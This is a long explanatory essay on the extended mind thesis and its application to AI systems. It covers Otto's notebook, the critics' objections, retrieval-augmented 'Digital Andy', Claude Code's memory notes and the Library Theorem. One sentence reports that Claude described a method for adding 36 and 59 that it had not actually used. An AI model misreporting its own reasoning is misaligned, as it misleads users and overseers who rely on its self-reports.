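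Lean proposed no steps itself, but during training its verdicts on millions of attempts changed which steps AlphaProof's network proposed. AlphaProof's developers had a network translate about a million problems into formal language, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them and variations on them. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof's network more likely to suggest steps of that kind. This continued during the contest, where the system practised on variations of each problem until it had a full solution. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Lean as an environment for the network to learn in.

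So a network could learn from a checker, later work without it, and still keep some of the intuition it gained from that training. Likewise, a child who no longer uses a physical abacus keeps some of the skill gained from using one. People also learn from being told they are wrong, but a good teacher explains the mistake, while Lean can only show where a proof fails.

How much this matters for the 2025 results depends on the model. OpenAI's team trained its model on tasks that are hard to verify and did not use formal verification tools, so a checker contributed little to its gold medal at either stage. Luong and Lockhart say that Gemini's training included theorem-proving data, but they don't say whether a checker helped produce it. For the models behind the 2026 results, the accounts of the discoveries don't describe the training. The companies have not published enough to credit those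 results to networks alone or to symbols.

### A proof that nobody has grasped

On 25 November, two days after Anthropic posted its proof of VP ≠ VNP, Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) noted that no mathematician had yet checked the proof. Lean had already accepted every step, so people could know that the theorem was true before anyone could explain why.

People can also check a proof without understanding it when no computer is involved. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985, when his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the result until years later, after he and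 Sophie Laplante had written a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, and trusts their authors and the people who have read the proofs.

An explanation of the Jacobian map came soon after its discovery. Tao shows that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to make a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can arise in three ways, because any of those factors could have been the original linear polynomial. This explains why the map sends three points to the same place, which the original formula does not explain. But Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen can explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

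STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* raises the concern that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. The committee was also worried about getting too many submissions. The previous two conferences had about 800 each, and the list for 2027 has 1,665, despite a limit of five per author.

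Authors may use AI, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

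The video is a fairly weak test. A determined author could rehearse a script written by a model and give a good talk, and nobody would interrupt. Sipser's question worked because Fortnow had not prepared for it. A short live interview would be more revealing, but with 1,665 papers it would take the committee a lot of time.

The rule applies only to people, so it doesn't help to decide whether a model understands the proofs it finds. Asking the model to explain its proof wouldn't settle this either. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that found many of them, so being good at finding proofs doesn't guarantee being good at writing them up. Claude also gave a fluent account of how it added 36 and 59, but it described a method it had not used. An examiner could learn more by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions and asking which step now fails. The same question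 would work for a student, a professor or a model, and Lean could often confirm the answer.

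## Otto's notebook and the limits of a human mind

Many people can follow a long proof only with the pages in front of them. Philosophers disagree about whether such pages are part of a person's thinking or only a tool for it. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the best-known argument that external things can be part of thinking, using a story about two people who want to visit a museum.

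Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down useful information to look up later. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and walks there too.

Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

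### The argument in steps

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button that rotates it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in position.

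Suppose a future player has a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily count it as such were it inside the head. They also give the example of long multiplication on paper, for which they cite the *Parallel Distributed Processing* books.

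The story about Otto takes the argument from processes to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler calls the more contentious part. It can go like this:

1. The address in Inga's memory counts as a belief because of what it does. It is there when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains why she walks to 53rd Street.
2. The address in Otto's notebook does the same for Otto.
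3. By the parity principle, being inside or outside the head makes no difference in itself.
4. So Otto, too, believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up.
5. The address is in the notebook, so part of Otto's belief, and therefore part of his mind, is outside his head.

The second premise depends on how Otto uses the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers name four features of the case. The notebook is always available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily find the information in it. He automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed that information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs this last feature, because people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

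Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself by reading. They say this adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believes her memory contains the address. Otto does have to look at a page, but the robot in the *Terminator* films sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they still seem to be memories. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga could also forget the address if she got drunk.

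Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend entirely on the brain. They argue only that a process can be cognitive without being conscious, as when someone retrieves a word from memory. They also say that people *ought* to use the word "belief" in a way that covers Otto's case, though they don't claim that people ordinarily do. They think this wider category would be more unified and more useful in explanations.

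### Connected to a mind or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the assumption that whatever is closely connected to a thinker must be part of the thinker. They open with a joke that illustrates it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it.

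Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they call it obvious that being inside the skull is not what makes a process cognitive. They compare thinking with digestion, which happens partly outside the body in some spiders that inject enzymes into their prey and later suck out the partly digested contents. They believe thinking could also have happened partly outside the body, but in fact doesn't. When someone multiplies 347 by 957 on paper, they say, the brain does the thinking and the paper saves it from having to remember the carries.

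Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* with a new version of the joke: Why did the neuron think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. No single neuron thinks, but neurons are parts of a system that does. Clark says the notebook, which doesn't think either, can also be part of such a system. Connection alone isn't enough to make it one, which is why the original paper discusses availability and trust at such length.

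This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil, but it doesn't show that availability and trust are the right conditions, because a tool could meet all of them and still be only a tool. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a test for whether a process is thinking, before anyone decides what its parts are. They admit that psychology has no agreed test. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, counts the alleged fallacy and the missing mark among the main criticisms of the extended mind thesis, and defends the thesis against both.

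### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa propose part of a test, which is that thinking must involve "non-derived content", meaning that does not come from a convention. The written word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way. People never agreed on what a pattern of brain activity would mean, and they couldn't have, because they can't pick out the right patterns to assign meanings to. On this view, Inga's memory has a meaning of its own, while the meaning of Otto's notes comes from English.

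Clark's first counterexample is a person who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles. Only convention makes the overlap stand for the members that two sets share, yet imagining the circles is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention gives drawn circles their meaning and explains why people came to imagine them, but it doesn't follow that the mental image also gets its meaning from convention. Similarly, people could not have pictured cars before someone invented them, but a mental picture of a car doesn't get its meaning from convention.

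The mental abacus is a real case of the same kind. A bead above the bar of a soroban means five only because people use it that way, and a child who adds with imagined beads is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa would have to say that the bead's meaning is conventional but the meaning of the child's image of it is not. That position is consistent, but it requires a theory of how brain states get their meaning, and philosophers disagree about which of several theories is right.

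Clark's second counterexample is harder to answer. He imagines Martians whose brains can store an exact picture of a page of text, which they read later. The stored picture seems to be part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian reads it, although its words have only conventional meaning. If so, conventional meaning can't disqualify Otto's notebook. Clark adds that when Otto reads the address, the whole process includes brain states with meanings of their own. Adams and Aizawa could still exclude the notebook because Otto has to pick it up, find the page and read it, none of which Inga does. That argument doesn't depend on where the meaning comes from, but it needs evidence that these differences matter.

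### Notebooks that don't behave like memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, the view that thinking happens inside the organism even when it relies on the surroundings. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend, the only other person in the room. They could compare everything in the room with a detailed mental picture of the friend, but it is easier to look for whatever is moving. The room makes the problem simpler, and a psychologist who ignored it would misunderstand what the brain was doing. It doesn't follow that the room is part of the person's mind. Similarly, historians need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

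Rupert then compares notebooks with memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn the names of married couples. The experimenter says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They take longer than they would with completely new names, because the old pairs interfere with learning the new ones. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook can read the answer from the second list.

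Another experiment used pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". People who made up their own sentence connecting the words remembered the pair better than people who read one, such as "The cow chased the ball". A notebook would preserve the pair equally well whoever thought of the sentence. Rupert infers the notebook results without testing them, but it is hard to imagine them turning out otherwise. A notebook is also slower than memory. A person can keep track of a long conversation in memory, but someone who had to leaf through notes before each reply would bring it to a halt.

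Clark has since replied to this kind of criticism that Otto and Inga were never supposed to be alike in detail. For him, the important similarity is that the stored information is ready to guide reasoning and behaviour in both cases. Rupert anticipates this reply. He doubts that defining memory broadly enough to cover anything a person can store and retrieve would explain much. The memory systems inside the head at least share some laws. For instance, results from many different experiments on learning and forgetting fit curves of the same mathematical form, and there is little reason to expect notebooks to fit them.

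This evidence weakens the claim that psychology would gain by treating notebooks and memories as one kind of thing. It is less of a problem for everyday explanations. To predict where Otto will go, a friend needs to know only what he wants and what is written in his notebook, and talking about his beliefs is a convenient way to put this. But someone who accepts embedded cognition can make the same prediction by saying that Otto trusts his notebook. The extended account is one step shorter, but it requires a much larger change in what counts as a mind.

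### How far a mind could spread

If a notebook can be part of a mind, it is hard to say what can't be. Rupert's example is directory assistance, the telephone service that gives out people's numbers. Otto can call it easily at any time, and he believes whatever the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already knows the number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Smartphones have since made the problem worse, because many people now carry far more information than Otto had in his notebook.

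The fourth condition solves the problem, since Otto never consciously accepted those numbers, but Rupert thinks it creates two new problems. First, people seem to acquire some ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a notebook than of a brain. Second, conscious acceptance happens inside the head, so if information has to pass through the conscious brain before it can count as a belief, the boundary between the brain and the world matters after all. Clark had elsewhere suggested that an external resource should be tailored to its user. Rupert replies that if King Otto ordered his subjects to compile a directory for him personally, he still wouldn't know everyone's number.

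Clark and Chalmers think that "belief" applies less and less clearly, with no sharp boundary, as a case loses the features of Otto's. They think the internet probably lacks several of these features for most people. But they allow that if a couple depend on each other closely enough, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter at a diner's favourite restaurant might hold the diner's beliefs about their favourite meals.

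A defender could also keep the fourth condition and accept that the conscious brain has a special role. The thesis is only that *some* parts of a mind are outside the head, which Rupert concedes is consistent with that role. So the objection that the mind would grow without limit does not refute the thesis. But if the conscious brain decides what counts as part of the mind, it becomes more natural to describe the notebook as something the brain uses.

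### Whether thinking has to be felt

In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, Dror and Harnad (2008) give a simpler reason for excluding notebooks. They hold that only systems with mental states, meaning felt states, think. They find a mind spread across people and objects as improbable as the US government having a migraine. A telescope helps people see further without being part of their seeing, and they think books, calculators and computers likewise help people think without being part of their thinking.

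Dror and Harnad also argue that without feeling as a test, the boundaries of cognition become arbitrary. When a toaster is toasting bread, someone could describe the bread as part of the toaster's state or as something separate that the toaster acts on, and little depends on the choice. They argue that "cognition" could be applied just as loosely, which they see as a reason to tie the word to conscious experience.

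Clark and Chalmers could reply that Inga still believes the museum is on 53rd Street when she is asleep and feels nothing about it. Dror and Harnad agree that much of the machinery of thought is hidden. A person who recalls that seven times nine is 63 is conscious of recalling it but doesn't know how the brain found the answer. They ask whether the hidden machinery could include Google or other people's heads, and leave that question to the reader.

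If unconscious processes can belong to a conscious person's thinking, then consciousness alone can't explain why those processes must all be inside the body. Dror and Harnad also argue that thinking stays inside the body because tools only supply the body with input and receive its output. Clark and Chalmers deny this about Otto's notebook. They treat Otto and the notebook as one system, so they see reading a page as more like an exchange between two parts of a brain.

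The critics also disagree with one another. Adams and Aizawa assume that cognition does not have to be conscious, so they exclude the notebook for reasons that don't depend on consciousness.

### Aids that differ from the brain

Otto's notebook replaces a memory that he has lost. Most aids to exact reasoning do something that no brain has ever done well. Take a piece of school algebra:

```
x² + 6x + 5 = 0
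x² + 6x + 9 = 4
   (x + 3)² = 4
```

The person adds 4 to both sides because x² + 6x + 9 is a perfect square. So x + 3 is either 2 or −2, and x is −1 or −5. Every symbol stays on the paper while the person thinks, so the person can look away for an hour, then come back and compare the first line with the third.

The parity principle doesn't fit this example well. To apply it, we imagine the paper's role being filled inside the head and decide whether we would count that as part of thinking. But human memory doesn't hold line after line of symbols unchanged. We can imagine a brain that does, like the Martians', but then the answer depends on our intuitions about Martians.

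The philosophers Richard Menary and John Sutton developed a later version of the thesis, in which an external aid matters because it differs from the brain and makes up for what the brain does badly. The inner and outer parts therefore do not need to match. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* cites Sutton for this idea of complementarity, and quotes Robert Wilson and Clark, who describe inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

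On the complementarity view, Rupert's evidence counts in the notebook's favour, since a good reason for keeping a notebook is that old entries don't interfere with new ones. Complementarity also fits the history of notation. The psychologist Merlin Donald, whose theory Adams and Aizawa describe, calls external symbols "exograms", by contrast with "engrams", the traces that memories leave in the brain. He argues that exograms made formal arguments and systematic measurement possible. The brain also adapts to its tools. Landy and Goldstone's students had practised algebra so much that they tended to see closely spaced symbols as a group. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that a child's brain develops in ways that complement the tools the child learns with.

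Someone who believes in embedded cognition, however, can accept all of this. A hammer is useful because it is harder than a hand, but that doesn't make it part of the hand. So complementarity explains why an aid helps, but we need a further argument to show that the aid is part of the thinking.

Menary counts writing symbols as a step in solving a problem. Someone who has learned algebra usually writes the second line of their working to see what the third should be, rather than solving the whole equation mentally and copying out the answer. His argument is more convincing for algebra than for Otto's address, because the complete solution may never have been in the person's head at any one time. Any good explanation of how they solved the equation has to mention the page. Rupert would say that explanations of the invasion of Poland have to mention the economy, too. The comparison is weaker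 here, because the economy of the 1920s came years before the invasion, while the page changes at every step and affects the next one. Rupert could still say that the brain thinks between the steps and the page only records them.

### A crew and its instruments

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins drew the boundary much more widely. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he studied navigation on a US Navy ship and treated the whole bridge team and its instruments as the thing to be explained.

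Navigators near a coast can find their position by taking bearings. One person looks at a lighthouse through a sighting instrument and reads its direction, and someone else may do the same with a church tower. A third person writes the numbers down, and a fourth draws a line on the chart from each landmark. The ship is where the lines cross. Each direction becomes a number on a dial, then a spoken word, a log entry and finally a pencil line. No member of the team has to do the whole calculation.

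Hutchins described this as computation, in the same terms cognitive scientists use for a single mind. According to Rupert, Hutchins also held that a group can remember, perceive and consider hypotheses, and can be in a mental state that none of its members is in. This goes beyond Clark and Chalmers. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) explains that they ask when an aid becomes part of one person's cognitive system, whereas research on distributed cognition studies how people, objects and established practices share the work.

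Adams and Aizawa don't object to studying how people think at work instead of in a laboratory, but they do object to inferring cognition from computation, because a team can pass representations around while all the thinking happens in its members' brains. Rupert leaves open whether groups have minds, but considers individual people a safer place to start.

The method is useful whether or not the ship's crew has a mind. If the lines on the chart fail to cross where they should, someone may have misread the dial, misheard the number or drawn the line at the wrong angle. An investigator who studied only one sailor's brain could easily miss the mistake, so the investigator has to follow the number from person to person.

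### People who use generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) applies the extended view to people who work with AI, arguing that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that people should weigh the dangers and benefits of AI with this in mind. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* similarly places language models in a tradition that goes back to counting with notches on bones.

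Older aids left their users to bring ideas together. A notch on a bone records what somebody counted, and a calculator carries out an operation its user has chosen. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) accepts the comparison between language models and earlier tools when the models are used to look things up or follow procedures, but finds it misleading for reasoning that brings ideas together, because a language model can do that too.

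Trust is a more immediate problem for the thesis. Language models still make mistakes, so a sensible user checks anything important. The four conditions then give an odd result:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Directory assistance | Chatbot with a trusting user | Chatbot with a careful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available and regularly consulted | Yes | Yes | Often | Often |
| Easy to get information from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
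| Automatically endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consciously endorsed in the past | Yes | No | Not if the answer is new | Not if the answer is new |

Someone who believes everything a chatbot produces comes closer to having an extended mind than someone who uses it well. If extending the mind is supposed to be an achievement, the opposite should be true.

In the later list of conditions that Adams and Aizawa quote, Clark says that people should not usually have to examine the information critically, "unlike the opinions of other people". A defender could point out that people don't trust their memories completely either, and may go back to check a front door they remember locking. But careful users treat a chatbot's answer very much like another person's opinion.

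Users could also check an answer once and save it in a file. The entry would then be quite like one in Otto's notebook, because they would have consciously accepted it and could rely on it later. But only the file would be part of the user's mind, not the model that produced the answer.

A better reply is that Clark and Chalmers meant the four conditions to apply to beliefs. The Tetris player doesn't have to endorse a rotation in advance for it to help with the problem. Likewise, a writer might ask a model for five objections to a draft, reject four and rewrite a paragraph because of the fifth. The writer has not automatically endorsed any of them, but the exchange has shaped the reasoning at every stage. On the extended view, a careful user could therefore have an extended thinking process without any extended beliefs. This possibility fits the 2025 article's discussion of hybrid systems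 better than Otto's story does.

It also makes the writer's share of the thinking harder to determine. As the model supplies more of the argument, the pair becomes less like one person with a notebook and more like two people working together. Some philosophers have responded by changing the theory. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a new criterion alongside trust and reliable connection. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate term for some uses of generative AI and discusses the risk that the system may have much more generative power than the person using it.

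### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about facts. An experimenter could check whether people with notebooks show the interference that Rupert describes in memory. Adams and Aizawa also present their main claim as empirical. They think scientific laws of thinking hold inside brains and don't extend to combinations of brains and tools. A psychologist who discovered laws covering both would give them a reason to change their minds. Whether consciousness depends only on the brain is also a factual question, although nobody knows how to test it conclusively.

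Both sides of the disagreement about Otto agree about what he wrote, what he can remember, and what he will do when he hears about the exhibition. They disagree about whether to call the note part of a belief, and more facts about Otto would not settle that. Clark and Chalmers more or less acknowledge that the disagreement is about a word when they say how people ought to use "belief".

Still, some ways of using a word are more useful than others. Adams and Aizawa recall that Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher, tried to discover what heat is by listing hot things, including sunlight, damp hay and strong vinegar, which burns the skin. People could have gone on calling all of these hot, but no single theory explains them, so the category was of little use to science. The same test applies to "cognition". Rupert's evidence suggests that a psychologist studying forgetting should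 keep notebooks and brains apart. A psychologist studying how a crew finds its position, or how a student solves an equation, has good reason to study the people and their instruments together. Both can be right, because they are explaining different things. Someone comparing people with language models can also include the tools or leave them out, provided they do the same for both.

Clark and Chalmers think the choice could have moral consequences, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A thief who took Otto's notebook would leave him unable to find the museum or remember why he had wanted to go. Stealing a notebook from Otto would therefore be much worse than stealing one from Inga, even if Otto's notebook was never part of his mind.

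## Retrieval, note files and the limits of a language model

Otto carries a notebook because his memory is failing. By default, a language model starts each conversation with nothing from the last one, so developers give it outside stores of text that it can search or write in. Some philosophers now ask whether such a store could be part of the model's thinking, as Clark and Chalmers said of Otto's notebook.

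### Digital Andy

*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a program that answers questions as Clark might. Other researchers had imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by training GPT-3 further on his writings, which changed the network's weights. Digital Andy leaves the weights unchanged and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input.

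Smart and colleagues collected 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and divided them both into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. A separate network, called an embedding model, turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings got similar lists. When someone asks a question, the Digital Andy app uses the same network to turn it into a list, then picks out the pieces whose lists are nearest to the question's.

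To measure how near two lists are, the app squares the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers and adds up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers: (0.9, 0.1) for a question about a cat, (0.8, 0.2) for a paragraph about pets and (0.1, 0.9) for a paragraph about robots. The question's distance would be 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 from the pets paragraph and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 from the robots paragraph, so the app would rank the pets paragraph first.

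The app then puts the 20 nearest paragraphs, or the five nearest sections, into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and tells the model to answer as Clark.

"Wideware" is Clark's word for things outside the body that carry out part of a person's thinking. Smart and colleagues asked 20 questions in four conditions, and also asked one about Clark's cat, Lolo.

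| Retrieval | Told to answer as Clark | "What is wideware?" | "Who is Otto?" | Question about Lolo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Sections | Yes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| None | Yes | Right | Right | Wrong |
| None | No | Did not know the term | Said the name is Germanic | Wrong |

Clark mentions Lolo in one paragraph of a 2003 book. The paragraph search ranked that paragraph first, but the section search missed it because the numbers that represent a long section mostly reflect its other topics. This was a retrieval error, and a better language model could not have corrected it unless it already knew about Lolo.

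### What the model already knew

The third row of the table complicates the comparison between Digital Andy and Otto. GPT-3.5 explained wideware and Otto correctly when told only to answer as Clark, so its training data probably included Clark's work. Otto, however, has the museum's address in his notebook but not in his head.

Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem and respond by imagining that Inga has a notebook too. If she looks up the address when she could have remembered it, the notebook still guides her walk, just as Otto's guides his. Likewise, a person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if they could have done it mentally. But if Inga read the address, ignored it and relied on her memory, the notebook would contribute nothing. It therefore matters whether GPT-3.5 used the passages.

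Some evidence suggests that it did. GPT-3.5 occasionally referred to the retrieved information despite instructions not to. Its answer about the "Dark Room Problem" also included the connection with predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Clark has written about at length, only when retrieval was used. But Smart and colleagues took only one answer per question and judged it informally. A stronger test would be to put false passages in the prompt and check whether the answers changed.

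The redundancy problem is also partly an accident of choosing a famous philosopher. A store of unpublished papers would not have raised it.

### Who starts the search

The other difficulty, which the paper calls the agency problem, is about control. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, but GPT-3.5 never initiates a lookup. The app receives the question, searches the database, builds the prompt, calls the model and displays the answer.

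Smart and colleagues put the problem to Digital Andy, using an imaginary case in which George looks things up for Otto. Digital Andy replied that Otto's mind could still be extended. Smart is less sure that the case is similar, because George might be acting on Otto's request or watching for what Otto needs, whereas the app calls the model. It would be just as reasonable to call the model part of the app's extended system as to call the app part of the model's. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system. A footnote adds that the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters, and that the paper gives the views of its lead author, Paul Smart.

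People don't recall everything deliberately. A smell can remind someone of a childhood kitchen, and the memory is still theirs. By the parity principle, information that a language model receives without requesting it might also count as part of its memory.

The verdict also depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. In the paper, the name first refers to the model together with the retrieved passages, but in the agency argument it refers to the model alone. If it also covered the app, Digital Andy would start its own searches and the agency problem would disappear.

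Smart and colleagues think newer systems escape the problem anyway. In "active" retrieval, a model answers from its weights when it is likely to do well and calls for a search when it isn't, which also makes redundancy less likely. The decision to search depends on the probabilities the model gives to the words of a first attempt. If a separate program reads those probabilities and starts the search, the model has supplied only a signal. An ordinary tool call is a clearer case, because the model produces both the request and the search terms. The harness still has to carry out the search, but Otto's brain similarly relies on his hand to turn the pages of his notebook.

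Two researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 gave 50000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000, and advised people to do such sums with a phone app. Smart and colleagues reply that an unaided brain is no better equipped for such sums, so models should be allowed to use tools too. The example doesn't suit their argument, since most adults could solve that equation in their heads. Long multiplication would be a much better example.

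### An agent's own notes

Many models now work as agents, meaning that a harness runs them through the steps of a long task. Some of these agents keep notes and read them later, unlike Digital Andy, which only reads what Clark wrote.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* documents how this works in Claude Code, the company's harness for programming. Each session starts with an empty context window. Users can write standing instructions in one set of files, and a feature called auto memory lets Claude keep notes of its own in a separate folder for each project. The folder might look like this:

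```
memory/
  MEMORY.md            a short index of the notes
  debugging.md         how earlier bugs were fixed
  api-conventions.md   design decisions
```

Suppose a user types "always use pnpm, not npm", referring to two programs for installing JavaScript libraries. Claude writes a tool call to save this instruction in the folder, and the harness edits the file. The next session starts without the earlier conversation in Claude's context, but the harness loads the first 200 lines of `MEMORY.md`, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is shorter. If the note is in the loaded text, Claude can use pnpm without another reminder. The harness does not load `debugging.md` then, but Claude can open it with another tool call if it looks useful from the index.

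Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar feature for developers building their own applications. The feature automatically instructs the model to "assume interruption", because its context window could be reset at any moment and it would lose whatever it had not written down. Turing's forgetful clerk depends on notes in the same way.

Claude Code's notes at least partly meet the first condition for Otto's notebook, which is constant availability and regular use. The index is there in every session, whereas Otto could leave his notebook behind. But the notes stay on one computer, and Claude may never open the topic files. The harness also loads the index without a request, as the Digital Andy app does, so only the topic files fully avoid the agency problem.

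The notes also meet the second condition, because a short index and one tool call make the information easy to get.

Automatic endorsement is less certain. Anthropic describes the notes and the user's instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that they influence Claude but don't compel it. Otto's notebook doesn't compel him either, but he reliably trusts what he reads in it. Anthropic warns users that if two of their instructions conflict, Claude may follow either. Rupert argued that notebooks, unlike human memory, don't let old entries interfere with new ones, but this assumes that the reader knows which entry is the latest.

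The fourth condition is that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past. Consciousness aside, it isn't clear who accepted Claude's notes. The session that wrote them has ended by the time another reads them, and the user may since have edited the file or switched to a newer model. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that several agents can write to at once, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Otto would need such a log only if he shared his notebook with other people. So whether an agent's notes are its own depends on what we count as the agent.

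### The Library Theorem

Index files like `MEMORY.md` help an agent find the right note without reading every one. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) works out how much reading an index can save.

The model can read one page at a time, where a page is at most as much text as the context window holds. The outside store has *N* pages. Without an index, the model learns nothing about a page until it opens it. In the worst case, the item it needs is on the last page it tries, so it has to read all *N*. If the item is equally likely to be anywhere, it reads (*N* + 1)/2 pages on average. With an index whose pages each point to *b* others, it needs at most

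⌈log_b *N*⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take 10,000 pages and an index with 100 entries to a page. The first index page points to 100 further index pages, and each of these points to 100 pages of notes. The model reads two index pages and one page of notes, instead of about 5,000 pages. Mainen calls the gap exponential because each extra level of the index multiplies the number of pages within reach by *b*.

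The savings grow if the model adds to the store as it works. Suppose it starts with an empty store, writes one page at each of 1,000 steps and looks up one item after each step. It will read about 250,000 pages in total without an index, but at most 3,000 with the same kind of index as before.

The theorem assumes that somebody has built the index and keeps it up to date, that the items have an order, such as alphabetical, and that the reader follows the index correctly. It covers how much work it takes to find things and leaves out what the model can work out once it has found them. It matters mainly when the store is much too large for the context window. The proof does not depend on neural networks. Its mathematics comes from the B-tree, a 1972 method of organising data, and applies equally to a person at a filing cabinet who can look at one sheet at a time.

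The experiments tested whether real models follow an index well enough to benefit. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to find the four-letter code that went with a given number, with ten such pairs on each page. Some stores were in random order, some were in numerical order and some also had a table of contents. Mainen repeated the last two conditions with the stronger GPT-5.4. The table gives the median number of pages each model opened, not counting the table of contents:

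| Items in store | GPT-4o-mini, random order | GPT-4o-mini, sorted | GPT-4o-mini, with index | GPT-5.4, sorted | GPT-5.4, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In a sorted store, a reader can open the middle page, rule out half the store and repeat. GPT-5.4 did this almost perfectly, while GPT-4o-mini lost track and did no better than in a jumbled store. With an index, neither model had to keep track, much as Zhang and Norman's students didn't have to remember rules when they used coffee cups.

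Mainen also gave GPT-4o-mini a false index, the kind of test that Digital Andy lacked. With 500 items, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so it was relying on the index.

Another result resembles the redundancy problem. When the store held encyclopedia entries instead of random codes, and the index had two levels, accuracy fell from 90% with 100 entries to 27% with 200. Most runs used all of their 100,000-token limit, and the typical run never opened a page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the subject and generating answers from its weights instead of looking them up.

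Familiar content can't be the whole cause, however, because the model got everything right with the same 200 entries and a simple one-level index. It seems to have gone wrong when familiar material was combined with a longer procedure. The comparison with GPT-5.4 used random codes, so a stronger model might not make this mistake.

Mainen recommends having language models build indexes, which requires understanding the content, and ordinary programs follow them. This need not bring back the agency problem if the model initiates the search. But the experiments used fixed stores with ready-made indexes. They did not test whether a model can organise its own growing notes well enough to find things later, which Claude Code's auto memory requires.

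Mainen concludes that a transformer with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a transformer with a tool, and that a model that does not use its index reverts to a closed system. The theorem does not establish this, because it shows only that the index saves an enormous amount of reading, which a defender of embedded cognition would expect of a good tool. A library catalogue saves a historian years of work, but few people would call it part of the historian's mind.

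### Where to draw the boundary

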